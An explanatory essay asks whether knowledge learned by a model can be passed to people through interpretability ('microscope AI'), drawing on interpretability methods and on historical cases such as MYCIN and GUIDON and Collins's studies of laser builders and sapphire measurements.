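# Can machine knowledge be transferred to humans without deploying the machine?

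## The proposal to study a trained model instead of using it

Microscope AI is a proposal from AI safety research for getting knowledge out of a powerful machine learning model without letting the model act or give advice. Developers would train the model to predict a body of data. Researchers would then study the model's internals to find out what it had learned about the data, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea comes from Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network's internals represent and compute. The proposal rules out deployment, which means using a model's outputs to guide or take actions in the world, but it allows researchers to run the model in a laboratory to study it.

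Olah's motive was safety, and researchers disagree about whether the plan would be safe or could keep up with rivals who deploy their models. The first question, though, is how much competence survives when knowledge held in one form is put into another that people can use. People faced this question long before neural networks. Competence here means measured performance on a task, and someone can perform very well without being able to explain any of how they do it.

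### Google Translate, opened up

The first full account of the proposal is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), which describes Olah's opinions on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities). Evan Hubinger wrote it after a long exchange with Olah and warned that it gave his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, complained that safety researchers talked a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world directly. He granted that agents would probably be more competitive, but didn't think any law compelled people to build them. In his view, people could instead train a predictive model on a lot of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and use the insights in whatever they wanted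 to do.

Olah's example was Google Translate. People normally use it to get translations, but to produce them the model has to contain a large amount of linguistic knowledge that nobody entered as rules. He imagined an interface to that knowledge, which a linguist might use to look up how the model distinguishes two senses of a word, without asking for a translation.

An older essay by Olah, which Hubinger quotes, uses the analogy of a telescope instead of a microscope. You can learn about a telescope by watching how it magnifies the sky, but the remarkable part is what you learn about the stars. Olah went further and claimed that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on, and much of the proposal depends on that claim.

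A year later, Hubinger's (2020) *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* turned the idea into a two-step plan. The first step is to train a predictive model on the data one wants to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization, meaning no internal search for the option that best serves some aim. The second is to use the same kind of tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that guide human decisions. Hubinger was unsure whether the first step can clearly separate models that optimize from models that don't. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" may have to run some sort of search, and a good model of the world ought to be able to answer such questions.

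The two accounts differ on who uses the knowledge. In the 2019 account, the insights could inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way", while in the 2020 account they guide people. Transferring the insights to people is harder than transferring them to a second machine, which is mostly an engineering problem because nobody has to understand them. A later formulation, which *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces, adds requirements for the model: it should predict "without reasoning about the effects of its predictions on the world", and it should do so using concepts that humans can understand. Training would therefore aim for readable internals, whereas the 2020 plan relied on the tools to make them readable.

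### Outputs, worked examples and internals

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) later used the name more broadly, for any use of interpretability to discover knowledge, even if the model is also deployed. Its examples include a network that researchers trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to see how faces affect rulings, and another whose analysis revealed previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* describes models of proteins in the same way. But Sharkey and colleagues also include a project that relied on what a model wrote. In that project, a language model turned psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, which the researchers used to generate hypotheses.

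A linguist could learn from a translation model in three different ways. She could read thousands of its translations and work out the regularities herself, which is learning from outputs and requires no access to the model's internals. She could have the model pick out sentence pairs that illustrate a distinction especially well, and practise on those worked examples. Or she could examine the model to find the numbers inside it that represent the distinction, which is learning from internals.

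Only the last of these is microscope AI in the original sense. Worked examples are hard to classify. If researchers found a pattern inside the model and used it to choose the examples, the knowledge came from the model's internals, even though the pupil sees only examples. If the examples are just items the model answered well, the pupil is learning from its outputs. A Go player who improves by studying a program's moves shows that people can learn from machines, but this is weak evidence that anyone can learn by examining a machine's internals.

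### What is inside a model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from an input, so they change with every sentence or image. Together these are the model's internals. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, pointed out to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that anyone with the model can see all these numbers. But nobody knows what they mean.

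A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that stands for something, such as the colour blue or a theme in chess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires that strengthening or suppressing the pattern change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Researchers also call a feature a concept vector when they write it as a direction in the space of activations.

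To test whether activations contain a given piece of information, researchers train a probe on them, which is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression. For example, they might run many sentences through a language model, record the activations at one layer, label each word as a noun or verb, and test whether the probe can predict the labels from the activations. If it can, the activations contain that information. A probe can only find information that researchers thought to look for, and they need an intervention to determine whether the model uses it.

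Sparse autoencoders are meant for the other situation, where nobody has a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector *h* as a longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list with a matrix *D*. In the standard form Barez and colleagues give, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the summed size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each column of *D* is then a candidate feature, and an analyst (or another model) reads through the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what it stands for.

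The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million such features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the features lacked a lot of what GPT-4 knew, even before anyone tried to name them.

This detour may be unnecessary. Researchers took it because single neurons seemed unreadable. In a famous example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread such cases and that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as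 sparse, predictable and open to concise description. The reception was mixed. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still have to turn what they read in neurons into something people can learn.

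An explicit statement is a rule, formula, description or theorem that someone can apply without access to its source. Tacit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder has not stated it or cannot. For example, English speakers say "a lovely little old house" rather than "an old little lovely house", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. All of a neural network's knowledge starts out unstated. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about whether some tacit knowledge can never be made explicit.

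### Finding it, stating it, learning it

Transferring knowledge from a model's internals to people takes three steps. Researchers have to find the knowledge in the network and put it into a form that can be used outside it, and then people have to learn to use it. If any step fails, people don't improve, so their performance alone doesn't show which step failed.

Researchers may fail to find knowledge in a model because the model never learned it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes experiments in which models predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probes showed that they had not internalised Newtonian mechanics. Better tools would not have helped researchers find the law of gravity in those models. This counts against Olah's claim that understanding the model implies understanding the data, or at least narrows it. Researchers recover whatever the model uses to predict,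 which may not be the mechanism behind the data, even when the model predicts well.

The opposite error is to find something the network never learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparently meaningful brain activity. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Any claim to have found knowledge in a model therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

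Looking for knowledge inside a trained model sometimes works well. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would do this by adding and carrying, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only by analyzing the network's internal workings after training. It helped that mathematicians already had a name for what the researchers found.

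Often a concept may have no name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and they deliberately allow for concepts with no natural human description. Olah guessed, according to Hubinger's report, that models' concepts get crisper as the models improve, up to about human level, and after that stay crisp but become increasingly alien. He also thought that a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has millions of lines. A translation that long could be entirely correct and still be more than any one person can understand. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* rightly separates this worry from the question of whether researchers can see inside a network at all, because the worry would remain even if they could see everything. The physicist Mario Krenn uses the phrase "dystopia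 of future science" for a future in which computers solve physics problems in ways physicists cannot follow, as quoted in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

Somebody then has to learn the rule, and a person who has read a correct rule may still be unable to apply it under time pressure to a case its author never pictured. But people can sometimes learn without a stated rule. The same Newsroom America item describes work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind in which chess grandmasters picked up a machine's concepts by solving puzzles, with no verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, but it was hard to judge how completely they understood the concepts. They may have gained some competence from the machine while their knowledge stayed at least partly tacit.

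### The share of the gap closed

Comparing a medical program with a chess lesson calls for a common yardstick, and a crude one is available. Test the learner before and after teaching, test the source on the same task, and compute

share of the gap closed = (learner after − learner before) / (source − learner before)

Suppose a novice gets 50% of the items right, a machine gets 90%, and the novice gets 70% after being taught what researchers found in the machine. The novice has gained 20 points of the original 40-point gap, so the share closed is one half. A share of zero would mean that the teaching didn't change the novice's performance, and a negative share would mean that it made performance worse.

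Researchers sometimes write the extracted knowledge as a formula or a set of rules and have a program apply it instead of a person. The share then reflects only how well they found and stated the knowledge, so a high share is not evidence that anyone could learn it.

Several things can make the number misleading. The worst is probably a missing control group, because people tend to do better on a second test from practice alone. If untaught novices went from 50% to 60% on the second test, the teaching accounts for only 10 of the 20 points, and the share drops from one half to a quarter. Easier items on the second test also inflate the gain, and they make the machine's 90% the wrong comparison, since that score came from the harder test. The number is also unstable when the gap is small. For an expert who starts at 88% against the same machine, one extra point counts as half the gap.

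The ratio can also exceed one. A network may have learned a sound regularity but still make scattered errors in applying it, and a clean rule drawn from that network keeps the regularity without the errors. If novices using such a rule reached 95%, the formula would give 45/40, or a little over 1.1. That would be an excellent result for the rule, but it can't mean that more than all of the machine's competence was transferred, and it could hide the novices' failures on some kinds of case the machine handled well.

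## MYCIN and GUIDON: medical rules written down, then taught back to students

In the 1970s a team at Stanford University turned what infectious disease specialists knew into several hundred rules, which a program called MYCIN applied to patients' cases. William Clancey, who joined the team in 1975, then built a second program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from the same rules.

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules obtained from human experts. Anyone could print its rules and read them in English, which is far more than researchers can do with a neural network. GUIDON, which taught those rules to students, therefore shows what can still go wrong after the knowledge has been found and written down.

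### From physicians to rules

*Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes MYCIN's first task, which was to choose antibiotics for bacteria in the blood. The team later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Physicians often have to treat it before a laboratory has identified the organism.

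The people who built such programs called themselves knowledge engineers. They questioned specialists, wrote the answers as if-then rules and ran the program on cases. When a specialist objected to the result, they looked for a missing rule to add or a faulty one to correct. By 1979, after four years of this, MYCIN had about 450 rules and several hundred facts in tables. One rule was, roughly, that if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the organism may be *E. coli* (0.4) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2), among others.

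The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it checked the conditions of every rule that drew a conclusion about organisms. This often meant trying further rules, until it reached a condition that only the user could settle, such as whether the patient had burns, and asked about it. A user who typed WHY got the rule that had prompted the question.

The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

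*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

The second rule thus removes a fraction *b* of the doubt that the first one left. Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 combine to give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, in either order, and supporting evidence can never take the total above 1. Another rule gave *E. coli* 0.2 if the patient was an alcoholic, so an alcoholic on steroids would reach 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

The formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so it counts a fact twice if two rules depend on it. Clancey (1983) found that the factors also mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his article on the epistemology of rule-based expert systems). A student who read "0.4" could not tell how much of the number reflected likelihood and how much reflected importance.

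### Ten cases of meningitis

The best evidence that the rules worked is a blinded comparison in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, none of them connected with the project, read a written summary of each case and prescribed drugs. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Each case had ten prescriptions, including the treatment the patient had actually received.

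Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two count as acceptable here.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
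|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
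| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which is too small a lead to conclude that the program was better. But it clearly scored in the specialists' range, and three of the five faculty members would have qualified as evaluators. A score of 65% is not low given how much the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators would have added a second drug, and they marked penicillin alone as not acceptable.

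Yu and colleagues credit the result partly to the way the rules combined the experience of several specialists, cases from the literature, recent journal articles and the records of hundreds of patients at three hospitals. The program also never overlooked a rare disease. In one case, five of the human prescribers missed tuberculosis, for which one clue was a week of headache before admission. However, the test suited a program, because everyone worked from paper and nobody examined a patient. Within that limit, the written rules retained much of the specialists' competence.

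### GUIDON and the student who was right

According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter that draws on a report by Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, the MYCIN team first believed that the program's rules already contained enough medicine to teach students and that only teaching skill was missing. To provide that skill, Clancey wrote about 200 tutoring rules that determined when to interrupt, what to ask and how much to reveal.

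The student played the consulting physician. GUIDON described a patient, and the student asked for more facts and suggested which organisms might be the cause. The program compared each move with what MYCIN had done on the same case and used the student's answers to estimate which rules the student already knew. Clancey had kept the teaching methods separate from the medical knowledge, so he could also replace MYCIN's rules with those of an engineering program called SACON. After about an hour's work, GUIDON could discuss the shape of a floor section.

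GUIDON ran into trouble when students reasoned sensibly in ways that MYCIN's reasoning didn't match. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) reproduces an exchange that Clancey calls pivotal. A student suggested that the organism might be *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as a reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. MYCIN did have a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with that organism, but the rule had other conditions that MYCIN hadn't settled yet. MYCIN had therefore drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could only report that none existed.

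It could have worked out that age was the relevant condition only if the rules had included each condition's purpose. The alcoholism rule also required the patient to be over 17. That condition came before the question about drinking only so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, and it wasn't evidence of anything. In the *Neisseria* rule, age was evidence, but the condition looked the same.

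### The tetracycline rule

In April 1975, a few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay asking why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule said not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8. (He gives the age as 7 in later papers.) In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

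MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children went straight from the child's age to the prohibition. It left out the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. The program could work without these steps because they are the same for every child. But a physician needs to know them to judge when to break the rule. If a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, treating the infection matters more than preventing stained teeth.

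Clancey called this missing layer support, meaning the reasons that justify a rule. He found two more layers missing. Structure is the way diseases and findings group together. MYCIN had a rule that went from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria, and Clancey had to expand it like this to make it intelligible:

low white cell count → weakened immune system → patient open to infection by organisms already living in the body → a family of gut bacteria → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella*

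None of the middle terms were in the rule. Nowhere did MYCIN's rules even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next. MYCIN had some strategy, but it was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. The program established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, because the rule's writers had listed the conditions in that order. Below that level there was no plan, and MYCIN tried the rules for individual organisms in the order in which people had typed them in. In one consultation, its questions covered alcoholism, hospital-acquired infection, two kinds of infection near the throat and ear, and removal of the spleen, in that order, although the first and last concerned the same organism. A student who imitated this sequence would have learned the order of data entry rather than a diagnostic strategy.

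These gaps did little harm to MYCIN's performance on ordinary cases, but they mattered when something unusual happened. Clancey mentions an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area from *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients normally catch by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Strange winds had carried the fungus there. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can work out that these patients caught it without travelling, but MYCIN's rules couldn't handle such cases.

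Clancey considered whether the rules should have spelled out the causes, and rejected the idea. Many steps in an infection can't be observed, so reasoning through all of them is a slow way to reach a diagnosis. Experts mostly use quick associations, and turn to causes when something doesn't fit or to check a diagnosis they already have. The associations that make a program or a practised physician efficient are therefore poor material for teaching a beginner, even when they are good enough for diagnosis.

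Adding every missing cause is not enough either. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go down to the chemistry of bonding, and how far it should go depends on what the student already knows. An explanation can also be useful without being true. Teachers long told medical students to picture bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid.

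Researchers using microscope AI could extract a correct rule from a network and still, as with the tetracycline rule, have no explanation of why it holds. Clancey could find the missing explanation in pharmacology, but if a network has found a regularity that is new to science, the explanation may not exist yet.

### NEOMYCIN, and the missing test

Clancey's remedy was to rebuild the knowledge. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a program that kept the medical facts apart from the procedure for using them. NEOMYCIN had an explicit tree of diseases, links from causes to effects, and a separate set of metarules, which are rules about what to do next. The metarules contained no medical terms. One was to pursue the unusual causes of a disease, if there were any, after the common ones. When the program applied this rule to bacterial meningitis, it looked up the unusual causes in the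 disease tree and considered each in turn. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules.

Much of the procedure came from Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician with a reputation as a good teacher. Clancey and Reed Letsinger taped his interviews and classes. Beckett repeatedly stopped students to give advice that contained no medical facts, such as to ask general questions before specific ones. The people who wrote the old rules also had to spend many hours helping to untangle them. NEOMYCIN supplied structure and strategy but largely left out support, which Clancey called a "bottomless pit". So it dealt with the student's complaint about *Neisseria* much better than with the puzzle about tetracycline.

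Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether students learned more from GUIDON. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey (1979) named the right test, which was whether a student facing new and difficult cases asks for the relevant facts and draws appropriate conclusions. He reported only that early dialogues risked becoming tedious and complicated. His 1986 review of six years' work contains no student scores. Tests of a program that inferred a student's reasoning from their questions used "synthetic" students, which were altered copies of NEOMYCIN.

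This is a pity, because the meningitis evaluation had already supplied a baseline. The medical student scored 30% and MYCIN 65%. If a class had started at 30% and reached 47.5% on equally hard cases after being taught, while an untaught class stayed at 30%, teaching would have closed half the gap. One student is a weak baseline, but a larger trial of the same design was possible. Clancey's analysis of why the rules worked poorly for teaching is persuasive, but without such a trial there is no evidence of how poorly they worked or how much NEOMYCIN helped.

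### Getting the rules, and keeping them

By 1977, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, had identified acquiring expert knowledge as the field's bottleneck. Computers could apply rules quickly, but each rule took hours of a specialist's and an engineer's time, and experts leave out much of what they know when interviewed. MYCIN's 450 rules covered two kinds of infection. The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" came into common use. It described the problem as one of effort, implying that engineers could extract the knowledge with enough patience or better tools.

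XCON's rules needed constant revision after they were written. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the program for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Digital credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year, but kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. By 1987, according to a paper by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen, XCON had 6,200 rules and about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but engineers found it increasingly hard to modify. They developed a new rule language that made the program's problem-solving steps explicit, much as Clancey had done for MYCIN, though their purpose was to make XCON easier to maintain.

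The longest attempt to write knowledge down by hand is Cyc. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 because he thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. MYCIN's developers had met the same problem on a small scale, and had to give the program a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Lenat wanted to enter such everyday knowledge until the program could learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the actual effort at around 2,000 person-years and 30 million statements, and Cyc never reached the point where it could learn the rest by reading. Language models have since learned much of this everyday knowledge from text instead of hand-written rules, but they store it in a form that nobody can simply read.

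### Bad notation, or knowledge that was never rules?

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that this approach was based on a mistaken view of how people learn skills. They said that people start with rules and later stop relying on them. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one responds to the whole situation because it resembles thousands of earlier ones. When an engineer asks experts for their rules, the experts have to fall back on the ones they remember from training. The Dreyfuses thought a program built from those rules would be competent but wouldn't match an expert.

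Feigenbaum complained that when an engineer shows a specialist a tidy rule, the specialist agrees, then adds that after you have seen enough patients you realise it isn't true after all. Feigenbaum concluded that expert knowledge consists of thousands of special cases. The Dreyfuses took his complaint as support for their view that the expert was remembering cases and wasn't using rules at all.

The engineers thought the fault lay in what they had written. Clancey blamed a notation that mixed reasons, plans and facts together, and XCON's maintainers blamed much the same thing. Lenat blamed a shortage of background knowledge. In principle, writing down more, or writing it better, could fix each of these problems.

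The meningitis evaluation is awkward for the Dreyfuses because MYCIN matched people anyone would call experts. They could fairly answer that a written case summary had already removed the bedside impressions they think expertise depends on. They also made an exception for programs like XCON, because its task involved so many combinations that even specialists had to work it out by rule. It is harder for them to explain Beckett, who could state a general strategy for diagnosis. Clancey's team analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that the student was following that strategy. This is one teacher and one student, but it suggests that at least some of what MYCIN left out could be put into words.

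Clancey also found that when he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. The Dreyfuses would expect this, but it also fits Clancey's explanation that experts may have forgotten the underlying causes or never learned them. In that case, interviewing those experts wouldn't recover the causes, but a textbook or another physician might supply them.

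By 1993 Clancey had moved some way towards the critics' view. He now rejected the idea that knowledge is a stock of things engineers carry from experts to students, and thought students also needed to know where a model stops matching medical practice. He wrote that if he could start again in 1975, he would give the students MYCIN itself and challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why.

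## Laser builders and crystal growers: skills that did not travel on paper

A few years before Clancey puzzled over the tetracycline rule, the British sociologist Harry Collins asked physicists how they had learned to build a new kind of laser. They had articles and reports by people who had already built one, but nobody he spoke to had built one from those alone.

If physicists can't rebuild a colleague's apparatus from a written description, a written account of what a neural network has learned might be no more useful. How well the comparison holds depends on why the physicists failed.

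### Seven laboratories and a laser

The device was the TEA laser, short for Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO₂ laser. An electric current through gas at atmospheric pressure tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, but a laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The laboratory had a working version in early 1968 and announced it two years later, when the military declassified it.

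Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, two run by government and five in universities. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

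The physicists had plenty to read. *New Scientist* carried a note in January 1970, the first journal article followed in June, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited that article. Some people also had preprints and internal reports. Several tried to build the laser from written sources alone and failed. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one of their staff had spent time there. Visitors often went home, failed and telephoned again. Go-betweens could not help either. Two physicists described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and neither succeeded.

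Secrecy is part of the explanation. The early articles mostly served to establish who had succeeded first. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article contains enough to show you've done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Rival universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Fuller articles might have solved this problem. A later one gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool, and an American university laboratory set out to follow it. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. This was the closest the study came to a fair test of whether written instructions were enough, but Collins published before the result was known.

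Other failures happened without any secrecy, because a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that people who worked from a diagram with every connection correct naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

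Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. The inventors of one version supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. The inventors couldn't have written a better account, because they didn't know what mattered either. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

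In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) doubts that this counts as knowledge. If physicists copied a short lead without realising that its length mattered, he argues, then the length was just a feature of the device they copied and not something anybody knew. He has a point, since some of what moved between the laboratories was a working design, which people can copy without understanding.

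### Ringing sapphire

The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. It is 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost in one cycle. If the object vibrates *f* times a second and its vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to 37% of its starting size, then

Q = π*f*τ

For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists elsewhere cared because gravitational wave detectors need mirrors that ring with a very pure tone. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the Glasgow group.

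To measure Q, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, and used a laser to watch the vibration die away. The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million gives a decay time τ of roughly 53 minutes, and a Q of 20 million gives under three minutes. Collins writes of ringing that lasts tens of years, which doesn't fit these figures. Friction in the thread or clamp and any remaining air drain energy from the crystal, so mistakes nearly always make Q look too low. A low reading in Glasgow could therefore mean poor technique or a worse crystal, and it did little to refute the Russians.

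In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q in either place, but the Glasgow team was still convinced because they had seen how carefully Checkhov worked. He left them a piece of sapphire, which they spent three weeks testing on 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in June 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the team measured a Q of over 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford on American-grown sapphire, with no Russian present.

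Most of what changed fits in a short table.

| | Glasgow before | After working with Checkhov |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk for most runs |
| Grease on the thread | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from someone's skin |
| Length of the suspension | About as long as in a real detector | As short as possible |
| Pumping before a trial run | About two and a half hours | About half that, with the best vacuum saved for the final run |
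| Same low Q several times in a morning | Tempted to accept it | Keep making tiny changes for days |

The thread needed the right amount of grease. With too much, the crystal wobbled, and with too little, the thread stuck and slipped. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin for this, and their notebook has entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread".

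Some of this had been in print since 1985, when Braginsky and two colleagues published a book that recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, between thread and crystal. The book also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough diagram and ignore its proportions. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience. An experiment has countless details that might matter, and the two sides attend to different ones, so the expert doesn't know what to mention and the learner doesn't know what to ask.

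After the visits, people could write down nearly all of what they had learned, as the table does. They still couldn't specify how much grease to use or how much care to take with the clamp. The visits may not have been the only way to succeed, since in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, with a tungsten wire. Collins suggests an easy addition to the written record: authors could state how many months and failed runs a result took, so that readers know how long to persist.

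### Rules for growing crystals

In *Where's the Expertise* (1985), Collins, Green and Draper examined more directly whether an expert system, the kind of program MYCIN was, could pass the craft of growing specialised semiconductor crystals from one person to another. Collins returned to this work in his book *Artificial Experts* (1990), and Richard Ennals's review of the book describes the program as meant to teach people to grow the crystals. Collins and his colleagues at the University of Bath built it with a simple toolkit called APES.

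The rules could capture what an experienced grower was able to say about the work, but not the part of the craft a person learns by doing it. Collins thought this omission caused insoluble problems only if non-experts were going to use the program, because someone who already grows crystals can supply what the rules leave out. Ennals remarks that this conclusion would be unwelcome to companies selling expert systems. His review gives no figures for how well anyone grew crystals with the program's help, so, as with GUIDON, we can't calculate what share of the gap the program closed.

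If Collins is right, that share depends heavily on the learner. Microscope AI would be fairly well placed, since its readers would be specialists in whatever the model had studied. Their expertise would help less if the model's methods were unlike anything in their own practice.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the idea that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. Consulting a rule is itself something people can do badly, for instance by picking the wrong one. If doing it well required consulting another rule, nobody could ever start, so some skill has to come before any rules. On Ryle's view, the Glasgow physicists could have learned Braginsky's book by heart and still been unable to make the measurement.

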